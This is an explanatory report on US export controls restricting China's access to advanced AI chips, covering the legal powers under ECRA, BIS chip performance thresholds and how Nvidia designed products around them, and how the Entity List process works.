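# US export controls on advanced computing for China: restricting technologies and restricting named companies

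## The legal powers and how three administrations have used them

Since 2018 the United States has used export controls to limit China's access to advanced computing: the chips that train and run artificial intelligence, the computers that contain them, and the machines and software that chipmakers need. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls. It restricts exports of certain classes of technology, such as powerful AI chips, to any buyer in China. It also names particular Chinese companies, of which Huawei is the best known, and requires a license for sales to them, often even for ordinary goods.

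Both methods rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS issues under that act. The first Trump administration (2017–2021) mostly restricted named companies. The Biden administration (2021–2025) added country-wide technology controls and restricted many more companies. The second Trump administration has tightened some restrictions and relaxed others.

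### What a license requirement does

A dual-use item is a good, piece of software or technology with both civilian and military uses. The definition in the U.S. Code counts uses in terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and law enforcement alongside military ones. AI chips qualify because the same processor can rank videos or help design a missile. "Export" is defined broadly enough to cover an engineer in California handing controlled source code to a foreign colleague at the next desk.

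Under BIS's *General Prohibitions*, the part of the EAR that sets out what exporters may not do, no one needs a license unless the regulations require one. When they do, the exporter must apply to BIS and may ship only if BIS approves, under any conditions it sets.

BIS can approve exports that require a license, so how much trade a license requirement stops depends on how BIS judges the applications. Its license review policy sets the standard. Under a presumption of denial, BIS normally rejects an application; under case-by-case review, it weighs each one on its facts; and some categories have a presumption of approval. BIS can greatly change how restrictive a control is by changing only this policy. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents from presumption of denial to case-by-case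 review for China, though sellers still needed a license. BIS can also approve applications that face a presumption of denial, as it clarified in October 2023, according to *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a report by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service.

Most US exports to China don't need a license. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022) put US exports to China in 2020 at $124.6 billion. About $22.6 billion of that was technology on the government's control list, and only $478 million of the listed technology needed a license. These figures predate the chip controls of October 2022, so they are a poor guide to AI hardware today, but they show how selective the system was when the current campaign began.

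### The statute

Section 1753 of ECRA, codified at 50 U.S.C. 4812, directs the President to control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items subject to US jurisdiction. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a foreign country, so US controls can still apply to a chip after it leaves the United States. The section applies to foreign persons as well as Americans.

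To carry this out, Section 1754 (50 U.S.C. 4813) requires the Secretary of Commerce to keep a list of controlled items and a list of foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security and foreign policy. The Secretary must restrict exports of controlled items to the persons and end uses on the second list. Congress thus authorized restriction by technology and restriction by name in consecutive paragraphs, and stated no preference between them. An administration can switch from one to the other, or use both on the same company, without a new law.

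BIS can also act quickly. Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule, take public comments and answer them before the rule takes effect, and companies can sue under the general administrative-procedure law if they think the rule is arbitrary. Section 1762 (U.S. Code, 50 U.S.C. 4821) exempts BIS's dual-use work from nearly all of this, including the ordinary provisions for judicial review. The main procedural duty left in that section is that the President must notify one committee in each house of Congress before any amendment to the regulations and explain the reasons for it.

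BIS often asks for comments anyway, but through an "interim final rule" that is already in force. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which covers Chinese firms' use of chips in foreign data centers, took effect on the day it was published, November 19, 2026, and allowed 60 days for comments. The government moved even faster that month to prolong the suspension of another rule. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) reached the Federal Register office on a Thursday afternoon and took effect the following Monday.

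Acting this quickly helps against buyers who would stockpile during a long comment period. It also makes the rules unstable, because a later administration can drop a control as easily as an earlier one imposed it. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration, but it left the text in the regulations for another eighteen months. Exporters were unsure which older requirements still applied. BIS had to issue guidance to clarify this a year after its announcement, according to the legal commentary *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

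BIS makes decisions through an interagency process that it chairs and that includes the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Section 1754 requires the Secretary of Commerce to consult all three. BIS normally writes the rules itself, but its press release on the remote-access rule of November 2026 stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written that rule and directed its release (BIS, 2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) cites a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

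### Three triggers, and one shipment

BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* tells exporters to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does. For advanced computing, most of these questions concern three triggers of a license requirement: the item combined with its destination, the end use, and the end user.

Suppose a firm in Oregon receives an order for sixty ordinary servers from an engineering company in Chengdu. (The case is invented.)

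The firm first checks whether the item and destination require a license. It looks for the servers on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number. The first digit gives the broad field, 3 for electronics and 4 for computers, so advanced AI chips fall under 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090. Goods that are subject to the EAR but have no entry of their own are classed as EAR99. Each entry lists the reasons for control, and the firm checks those reasons against China's row in a table called the Country Chart, where an X means that the sale needs a license. The firm finds no X for these servers, which contain no advanced chips. If they contained AI chips above the control threshold, the firm would need a license to sell them to any customer in China. The firm classifies the servers itself. It can ask BIS for a ruling, but if it misclassifies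 them by honest mistake, it still needs whatever license the rules require.

The next check is the end use. Suppose the buyer's emails mention that the servers will become part of a supercomputer in Chengdu. BIS restricts supercomputer projects in China as an end use, and its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) widened that restriction. The servers therefore need a license, even though they passed the first check. This trigger is weak because it depends on the seller's knowledge. A buyer who says nothing about the supercomputer and raises no suspicion may well get the machines.

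Last, the firm compares the buyer's name and address with the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that it reasonably believes are involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or at significant risk of becoming involved. If the Chengdu company is listed, its entry gives the policy for reviewing license applications and the items that need a license, typically everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 goods such as office furniture. License exceptions, which let many controlled goods ship without a license, are generally not available for listed buyers. The firm must also check the other parties to the sale, because a listed purchasing agent can trigger the license requirement even when the final user is not listed.

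If nothing turns up, the firm may ship.

Since November 17, 2023, BIS has also required a license to sell the most advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5, wherever the chips are going. A supplier would therefore need a license to deliver AI chips to a Malaysian subsidiary of the Chengdu company in Kuala Lumpur. D:5 is the group of countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the group includes China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong but not Macau, so the rule names Macau separately. BIS changes the group to follow the State Department's decisions on weapons. After State lifted the arms embargo on Cambodia in November 2025, BIS removed Cambodia from D:5 in February 2026.

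### "Is informed" letters

BIS can require a license for a sale even when its published rules do not. Section 1754(a)(15) lets it tell exporters "individually by specific notice" that they need one, without amending any regulation. Such a notice, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, binds only the company that receives it.

BIS relied heavily on notices to individual companies in the spring of 2025. In April it told Nvidia that the H20, a chip the company had designed to fall within the existing limits for China, now needed a license, as Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing. In May it sent letters to makers of electronic design automation software, which engineers use to lay out chips, requiring licenses for their sales to China. The Congressional Research Service reports that BIS withdrew the software requirement in July, after Beijing agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets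 for American firms.

The letter is BIS's fastest tool, and it gives buyers little chance to stockpile. But it is hard for outsiders to scrutinize, because they may learn of it only if the recipient chooses or is obliged to disclose it. It can also be unfair between competitors, because a company that receives a letter can lose orders to a rival that makes the same product and did not receive one.

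### From names to technologies, and partly back

The first Trump administration preferred to restrict named companies partly because of gaps in the control list at the time. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found in a survey of the rules before 2022 that the technology controls on China did not cover graphics processing units, the chips on which most AI runs. Unlisted Chinese companies could generally buy them freely, so officials who wanted to keep them from a particular buyer had to name the buyer or show a prohibited use.

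Restricting named companies appears to have brought much more proposed trade under license review. The value of license applications that BIS reviewed for China rose from $6.9 billion in 2019 to $112 billion in 2020, and the Congressional Research Service suggested that the listing of Chinese firms since 2019 might account for the increase. An application states only what a seller would like to ship, perhaps over several years, so the 2020 figure does not measure actual trade. Even so, it is more than two hundred times the $478 million of controlled technology that went to China under license that year.

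In October 2022, BIS began controlling exports of advanced chips to all of China while continuing to restrict named companies. The same rule tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese entities already on the Entity List. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the chip controls after Nvidia redesigned its products to stay within the original limits. In December 2024, BIS added 140 more entities to the list in one day, alongside new country-wide controls.

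Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the second Trump administration as comparatively inactive, at least until mid-2026. BIS added 143 entities from all countries to the list during 2025, then none in the first half of 2026. The administration's most ambitious step in restricting named companies was the Affiliates Rule, which extends list restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed parties. BIS suspended the rule within two months, during trade talks with China.

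| Date | Action | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | President Trump signs ECRA | Sets the powers |
| May 2019 | BIS puts Huawei on the Entity List | Tighter, by name |
| May 2020 | BIS extends US controls to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with US technology | Tighter, by name |
| December 2020 | BIS publishes a list of military end users | Tighter, by name |
| April 2021 | BIS lists Phytium, a chip designer, over hypersonic weapons | Tighter, by name |
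| October 2022 | BIS controls advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for all of China | Tighter, by technology and name |
| January 2023 | BIS extends the October 2022 controls to Macau | Tighter, by technology |
| October 2023 | BIS catches chips built just under the 2022 limits and adds the headquarters test | Tighter, by technology |
| December 2024 | BIS controls high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, and lists 140 entities | Tighter, by technology and name |
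| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter, by technology |
| March 2025 | BIS lists 42 Chinese entities | Tighter, by name |
| April 2025 | BIS requires a license for Nvidia's H20 | Tighter, by notice to one firm |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| May 2025 | BIS requires licenses for chip-design software | Tighter, by notice to several firms |
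| July 2025 | BIS withdraws the software requirement | Looser |
| August 2025 | BIS approves sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, with 15% of proceeds going to the government | Looser |
| September 2025 | BIS lists 23 more Chinese entities and issues the Affiliates Rule | Tighter, by name |
| November 2025 | BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year | Looser |
| January 2026 | BIS moves H200-class chips to case-by-case review | Looser |
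| November 9, 2026 | BIS extends the suspension of the Affiliates Rule to January 10, 2027 | Stays looser |
| November 19, 2026 | BIS restricts remote access to AI chips and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule | Mostly tighter, by technology |

### Two aims

Successive administrations have said the controls are meant to slow the Chinese military's use of advanced chips and to keep the United States ahead in computing and AI. These goals overlap but require different tools.

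If the concern is military use, it makes sense to restrict military users and their suppliers and leave other trade alone. Controls on named companies and end uses do this at modest cost to American sellers, but military users are hard to identify. China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to use commercial advances for military purposes, and the Congressional Research Service noted that it may defeat attempts to separate civilian buyers from military ones.

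If the aim is to keep a lead, the buyer's identity hardly matters, because a Chinese shopping company that trains a strong AI model narrows the gap just as a defense laboratory would. That aim favors controlling the technology for the whole country.

ECRA supports the military aim more plainly than the aim of holding China back. Its statement of policy in the U.S. Code refers to restricting items that would contribute significantly to another country's "military potential" and to preserving American military superiority. It also makes technological leadership a matter of national security, but this means keeping American firms competitive in world markets, not holding China back, and the government must keep checking that its controls do not harm that position. The statement also notes that controls by one country alone work less well where buyers can find the goods elsewhere.

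Both sides of the present dispute can therefore claim the statute's leadership aim. Those who want to relax the chip controls argue that sales to China keep American firms strong and Chinese firms dependent on them. Their opponents answer that the sales give China chips it cannot yet make well enough itself. The statute does not settle which side is right, and courts have little occasion to decide because ordinary judicial review is excluded. The choice is left to the administration in office, which must also decide how powerful a chip has to be before a country-wide control applies.

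## Restricting a technology: how chip thresholds are set and designed around

To restrict AI chip exports to a whole country, BIS has to define the chips by numbers that exporters can check against a data sheet. It picks a property to measure, sets the level at which sellers need a license, lists the destinations covered, and decides how to treat gaming cards and other consumer goods with similar circuits. BIS set thresholds for processors in October 2022, replaced them a year later, and added one for memory in December 2024. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, designed new products to fall below both sets of processor thresholds.

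### Choosing what to measure

Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying numbers and adding up the results, trillions upon trillions of times. A chip's usefulness for this work depends on how many of these operations it performs each second, how fast it fetches data from memory, and how fast it exchanges results with other chips. The speed of exchange matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.

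Counting operations is tricky because most AI chips can work at several levels of precision, and they run faster when each number takes up fewer bits. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers may perform 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. BIS therefore multiplied the speed by the number of bits, so that both modes score 4800. Exporters must use the highest score the chip can reach, based on the best figures in the maker's manual or brochure. They ignore the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros, which makers often advertise.

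Where to set a chip limit depends on what the government wants it to achieve. *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a change of aim that National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan announced in September 2022, a month before the first chip rule. The United States had long tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies, but now it wanted as large a lead as possible. BIS would have had to raise the limit as technology advanced under the old aim, but it could now leave the limit unchanged and let the gap between the chips China may buy and the best chips on sale widen as chips improved.

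### The October 2022 test

In October 2022, BIS required a license for chips that both scored 4800 or more and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, not counting traffic with their working memory.

These limits closely match the specifications of Nvidia's A100, which had been on sale since 2020. Nvidia lists the chip at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with chip-to-chip links of 600 gigabytes per second. Its score was 312 × 16 = 4,992, about 4 percent over the limit. The newer H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 989 × 16 = 15,824, and its links run at 900 gigabytes per second. Both chips needed a license for China.

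But the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia reduced the transfer rate, which mattered less to its customers than processing power. The Congressional Research Service reports that Nvidia made two chips for China, the A800 and H800, which kept the processing power of the A100 and H100 but had links of only 400 gigabytes per second. The rule also counted the H800's connection to its host computer, which adds 128 gigabytes per second, but the total of 528 was still under 600. The H800 therefore needed no license, even though its processing score was more than three times the limit. BIS had anticipated one workaround by covering chips that were "programmable to have" the higher transfer rate, so Nvidia could not just slow the links with software that a buyer might undo.

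Slower links slow training because chips spend more time waiting for each other. Engineers can recover some of this time by having chips exchange data less often or while they are calculating. A year later, BIS said it had learned that some chips its limits did not cover offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service.

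### The October 2023 test

BIS dropped the link-speed condition in October 2023 and replaced it with two measures, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. The regulation bases TPP on the multiply-accumulate operation, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. Data sheets by convention count this as two operations, so the formula is:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

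The exporter adds up the results for all the processing units on the chip. For Nvidia's chips, the total is the same as under the old method. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The area includes only logic circuits made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that advanced factories produce, so a designer can't lower a chip's density by adding cheap silicon with older, planar transistors to the package.

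The exact limits appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which reprints the whole control-list entry. A chip falls under 3A090.a or 3A090.b if it fits any row of this table:

| Control number | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1600 or more | 5.92 or more |
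| 3A090.b | 2400 or more, but less than 4800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 |

BIS added a density threshold to stop buyers from getting around the limit on each chip by purchasing more, smaller chips. If Nvidia cut the H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,956, below the 4800 limit. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so the density would stay at 19.4 and all four would still be controlled under 3A090.a. Cutting the H100 into ten would avoid the controls, because each chip would have a TPP of about 1,582 and the entry covers nothing below 1600. The buyer would then have to connect ten chips to replace each H100, which would require more wiring and power and add delay.

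The next table applies both tests to these chips. The speeds and areas come from Nvidia's specifications or, for the models it made only for China, from press reports of those specifications.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density | Links (GB/s) | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 | License | License (3A090.a) |
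| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 400 | No license | License (3A090.a) |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | License | License (3A090.a) |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 | No license | License (3A090.a) |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | No license | No license |

The A800 and H800 failed the new test because their TPP was over 4800 and link speed no longer mattered.

BIS set a presumption of denial for 3A090.a data-center chips going to China. It considered 3A090.b chips less dangerous, though a developer with enough money could still train large AI systems on them. It created an exception for these chips called Notified Advanced Computing. The seller must have a written purchase order and notify BIS, which has 25 days to review the sale with other agencies. If they don't object, the seller may ship without a license. Military users and military end uses don't qualify.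 BIS had received 66 applications under the exception by the time of GAO's report, about a year after the exception began.

### The H20 and its siblings

In November 2023, the month the new test took effect, Nvidia announced three more chips for China: the H20, L20 and L2. The H20 is a version of the H100 with fewer working cores.

The H20's TPP of 2,368 is 32 points under 2400, where the first row for 3A090.b begins. Nvidia could hardly have gone higher on one piece of silicon, because a data-center chip with a TPP of 2400 escapes the controls only if its density is below 1.6. That requires an area of more than 1,500 square millimeters, and the machines that print advanced chips can make them no larger than about 860. The H20 also had to keep its density below 3.2, which required more than 740 square millimeters at its TPP. Nvidia kept the H100's full 814 square millimeters but gave up most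 of its processing power.

The other two chips are just as close to other limits. According to specifications reported in the trade press, the L20 has a TPP of 1,912 and a density of about 3.14, and a density of 3.2 would have made it subject to controls. The L2 is far denser, but its TPP of 1,544 keeps it below the limit. GAO reports that, according to BIS, companies had slightly reduced their chips' capacity to avoid needing a license.

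Nvidia acted legally in designing chips to meet the published limits. A limit is better judged by how much performance buyers lose. The 2022 test reduced link speed but left Chinese buyers with all of the H100's processing power, while the 2023 test left them with 15 percent of it. The 2023 test was therefore much stricter on training, even though Nvidia found a way to sell chips under both.

The 2023 test was weaker on inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions or do tasks. Inference often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it can calculate, and neither TPP nor density measures memory speed. The H20 uses HBM3, a fast stacked memory, and had more memory bandwidth than the H100, according to press reports at its launch. Nvidia also restored the links between chips to 900 gigabytes per second, since the test ignored link speed. The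 letter that restricted the H20 in April 2025 covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, according to Nvidia's securities filing.

The end-use control on supercomputers in China also limits what buyers can build from chips below the control thresholds. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations, within 41,600 cubic feet. Computers linked over the internet across long distances do not count as a single system.

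### Consumer goods and destinations

A fixed limit covers more products every year, because ordinary chips keep getting faster. A gaming card that is harmless today could exceed a limit that BIS based on the best data-center chips of 2020. To prevent this, BIS excluded chips that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters", as long as their TPP is below 4800. Under this wording, a maker's advertising can affect whether it needs a license. Gaming chips above 4800 fall under 3A090.a, but sellers can use the notification procedure for them. BIS asked the public how to refine the limits to exempt more chips that pose no concern for training large AI systems.

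BIS also controls any general-purpose computer that contains even one controlled chip, since a buyer could otherwise import the chips inside computers. A commenter asked for an exception for civilian machines with a single such chip, but BIS refused because the exception would make evasion easy. BIS does not treat DNA sequencers or network security appliances as computers for this purpose, and it said it had not meant to cover routers and switches.

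The 2022 rule applied only to China. In 2023 BIS extended the license requirement to other countries under arms embargoes and to many more that raised concerns about national security or missile technology, apart from close US partners. BIS said Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers abroad. It normally approved applications for most of the additional countries, so the requirement worked largely as a check on where the chips were going. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a license for 3A090.a chips worldwide. In November 2026 BIS returned to the earlier country groups and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. Morrison Foerster's summary of that rule mentions no change to the TPP and density limits.

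### Memory for Chinese-made chips

Export limits on finished processors don't cover processors that Chinese companies make themselves. Those processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Without it, a fast AI processor sits idle much of the time because data reaches it too slowly. The Congressional Research Service notes that some experts see this memory as a key chokepoint for China's production of advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend series.

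In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to all of China. The control, 3A090.c, requires a license for memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter of the stack or package. A standard HBM3 stack carries 819 gigabytes per second and covers roughly 110 square millimeters, which gives it a density of about 7. The limit is low enough to cover much older memory too.

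The memory control does not apply to memory already packaged with a processor if the package mainly does processing. In 2025, the rule therefore did not stop Nvidia from selling the H20 with HBM3 inside, but a Chinese chip designer needed a license to buy the same memory separately. This fits the aim of holding back Chinese-made AI chips. The United States had also extended its controls to foreign-made memory, so the rule affected South Korean producers with operations in China.

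In May 2025, after BIS restricted the H20, Nvidia said it would develop a chip called the B30 that used GDDR7, a conventional type of graphics memory, and make it easier to combine several B30s. The Congressional Research Service also points to a gap in the controls on Chinese memory makers. Changxin Memory Technologies, which leads China's effort to make high-bandwidth memory, was not on the Entity List as of September 2025 and could still buy American chipmaking equipment.

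### Machines for making chips

China could eventually make the chips and memory it can't buy, so BIS also controls the machines China would need. The October 2022 rule described many of these machines by what they can do. One entry covers machines that deposit tungsten or cobalt one layer of atoms at a time and can, at temperatures below 500 °C, fill holes without gaps when the holes are narrower than 40 nanometers and more than five times as deep as they are wide. BIS also required licenses for less specialized goods if the seller knew they would help make advanced chips in China. BIS said it had chosen "key gateway items" that China needed but did not make itself.

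Equipment controls can keep working after a sale, because the machines need parts and servicing. Commenters asked BIS to allow replacement parts without a license for items that sellers had lawfully shipped before October 2022. BIS declined because the machines depend on those parts. A finished AI chip needs much less support from its maker after the sale.

Companies can design around limits on manufacturing too. Changxin reportedly recalculated the dimensions of its chips so that they fell below the 2022 limits, according to the Congressional Research Service. Many machines can make both old and new kinds of chips, so it is hard to restrict production of the new kinds without also affecting the old ones. In 2024 BIS added controls on some of these machines.

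### How BIS wrote the rules, and what industry said

The first rule set a test that Nvidia could pass by changing one feature, even though BIS had consulted technical experts and other departments. GAO found that BIS began drafting the rule in the spring of 2022, using public comments from 2018 on emerging technologies and information it received from the National Security Council in January 2022. Specialists at the Department of Energy and a committee of industry and government experts on information systems gave technical advice. Six other departments reviewed the drafts through the White House budget office.

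GAO analyzed 145 public comments on the 2022 and 2023 rules and interviewed four semiconductor companies, two industry associations and an outside lawyer. It grouped their complaints into ten kinds, including cost, complexity, breadth, lost business and poor coordination with allies. The interviewees disagreed about which was worst. Two companies said that differences between American and foreign rules hurt equipment makers more than chip designers, because equipment makers have strong competitors abroad.

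The complaints about complexity had some merit. One commenter pointed out that the 2022 rule counted "operations" without defining the word, and that the industry had no consistent definition either. Others told GAO that two engineers could read the same provision in completely different ways. BIS denied that only a handful of experts could understand the rules, but it agreed that its count of operations was ambiguous and replaced it with the TPP formula. In the document announcing this simpler test, BIS answered a question about the speed of chip-to-chip links by saying it was keeping that measure in the revised entry, but the revised entry doesn't include it.

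BIS conceded less to commenters concerned about lost competitiveness. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would take the market share American companies lost. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls that other countries did not match, and that it meant to keep its own as narrow as national security allowed. Another commenter said the rule had already significantly helped Chinese materials suppliers. BIS acknowledged that this could happen and promised to watch for it. GAO's report cannot resolve this disagreement because GAO did not assess whether the controls were achieving their aims.

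A factory also may not know the TPP of a chip it makes, because the customer designed it. In January 2025 BIS told factories and packaging companies to presume that advanced logic chips were data-center chips under 3A090.a, unless an approved or authorized designer vouched for the figures or the chip had few enough transistors. The basic limit was 30 billion, compared with about 54 billion in the A100. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, BIS scheduled the limit to rise to 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. BIS rarely schedules such changes. It has no schedule for raising the TPP or density limits, and promises only to review them regularly. In November 2026 BIS made the presumption harder to overcome.

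### Stockpiling before a rule

Companies also wanted more time before new rules took effect. They told GAO that BIS should go back to publishing proposed rules first, so it could learn about unintended effects before enforcing them. BIS officials said they might continue using interim final rules.

BIS brought the controls into effect quickly mainly to prevent stockpiling. It argued that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking machines and to store parts for future supercomputers. The controls on those machines took effect on October 7, the day BIS released the rule, and the chip controls took effect two weeks later. In 2023, BIS allowed about a month before most of the chip rule took effect. But Nvidia told investors that on October 23, six days after the rule's release, the government had ordered it to apply the new requirements to its data-center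 chips immediately.

Companies may anticipate a rule even when it takes effect immediately. BIS consults industry and other governments while drafting, and the press often reports its plans. In August 2024 Reuters reported that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were stockpiling high-bandwidth memory from Samsung in anticipation of US limits, which BIS imposed four months later. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS also sometimes issues temporary general licenses that let some sales continue after a control begins. Chinese antitrust terms from 2020 require Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors, which could help them stockpile when they expect a new restriction.

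Stockpiling is a bigger problem for a technology control than for a single listing, because any company in China that expects BIS to restrict a type of chip can buy it openly until the rule takes effect. These stockpiles delay the effect of the control, though AI chips lose value as newer chips come out. How much difference the stockpiles make depends on how long the control lasts and how quickly Chinese factories can supply replacements.

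### Civilian buyers and military users

A major practical advantage of a technology control is that BIS needs no evidence about the buyer. It doesn't have to show that a cloud company works with the army, and the company gains nothing by changing its name or buying through a newly founded firm in Shanghai. BIS cited China's military-civil fusion policy as a reason for this approach.

A drawback is that the rule treats hospitals and online shops the same way as weapons laboratories. It may also miss many of the chips the military uses. One commenter cited research showing that Chinese military systems rely mostly on older chips made in China, which American limits hardly affect. BIS conceded that some weapons may not need the most advanced chips, but said those chips are critical for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers that help design weapons.

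Commercial AI developers need the fastest chips in the largest numbers, but a missile designer may need only a few hundred less powerful chips, which the thresholds leave uncontrolled.

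## Restricting a named company: how the Entity List works

BIS can keep even ordinary chips from a weapons laboratory by putting the laboratory on the Entity List. Sellers then usually need a license to send it anything subject to US export rules, while buyers that aren't on the list can still order those chips without one.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) started the Entity List in February 1997 to warn exporters about foreign organizations that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction programs, according to its *Entity List* page. In August 2008, BIS widened the grounds for listing (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2008). It can now list a company for almost any activity it considers contrary to US national security or foreign policy, and it has used this standard against most of the Chinese computing firms it has named.

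### From proposal to vote

The End-User Review Committee, chaired by the Department of Commerce, decides who goes on the Entity List. Its other members come from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any of these agencies may propose a company by writing to the chair. Members of Congress and outside researchers can press for a listing but cannot formally propose one.

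The committee can list a company without proving that it broke a law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* requires "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the company has been involved in harmful activities, is involved now, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. American courts also use "specific and articulable facts" to describe the suspicion a police officer needs to stop someone on the street.

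Section 744.11 gives examples of activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, including supplying parts or financing for weapons and giving false answers when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) checks how a buyer uses American goods. Other activities can also qualify. A company can pose a significant risk of involvement in such activities because of something outside its control, such as a government that keeps preventing US officials from making their checks. The End-User Review Committee may not list a US person.

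Committee members vote within 30 days after the chair circulates a proposal, unless they all agree to wait. Adding a company takes a majority vote, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote. An agency that disagrees with the result can escalate it to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the President. If the committee cannot reach a majority, the matter follows the same escalation process.

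These voting rules make it easier to add a company to the list than to remove one. One department can block a removal that all the others want, though the others can take the case to the higher bodies, which can decide without a unanimous vote.

Commerce also has more control over additions than its one vote gives it, because the 30 days start only when the chair circulates the proposal, and the supplement sets no deadline for circulating it. This may matter in cases like Megaspeed, a Singapore company that was a large buyer of Nvidia chips. Commerce began investigating it in 2024 and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, but BIS did not list it until November 2026. According to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the delay and said that many departments had pushed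 for a listing but "Commerce had the pen". President Trump defended Lutnick as careful not to upset China. Days before the listing, Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill that would have made Commerce decide within 30 days.

Once the committee has decided, BIS can publish the new entry without further interagency review, although it has held back some approved listings during trade talks with Beijing. The committee can also notify individual sellers by letter instead of publishing an entry. BIS can use such notices to stop sales to a suspected front for a listed company, and may give them orally if it confirms them in writing within two working days.

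### One entry, line by line

The National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military, built Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, each of which was for a time the fastest supercomputer in the world. In 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told Intel that it needed a license to supply processors for Chinese supercomputer projects, and then refused the license. In February 2015, BIS's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) added the university to the list, along with the national supercomputing centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. BIS's stated reason was that the university had used American processors and circuit boards in the two Tianhe machines, which the US government believed were contributing to nuclear explosive activities.

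The Entity List is a table with five columns. The university's original entry gave the following information, with the address and citation taken from Iowa State University's *Universities on Lists of Parties of Concern*:

| Column | The university's entry | What a seller learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Country | China | Where to look, since BIS sorts the list by country |
| Entity | The university's name and abbreviation, and its address on Garden Road in the Kaifu District of Changsha, Hunan | The name and address to compare with the order |
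| License requirement | All items subject to the EAR | That even goods with no entry on the control list need a license |
| License review policy | Presumption of denial | That BIS will normally refuse |
| Federal Register citation | 80 FR 8524, February 18, 2015 | Where BIS published its reasons |

BIS amended the entry in June 2019 to add other names and addresses that the university used. In October 2022 it added a footnote that extends US controls to certain chips made abroad for the university. The 2015 notice is therefore out of date, and a seller has to check the current list. Some entries give only an address. BIS uses these when several listed companies share the address or when it does not know who is operating there. Anyone using the address needs a license to receive the goods specified in the entry.

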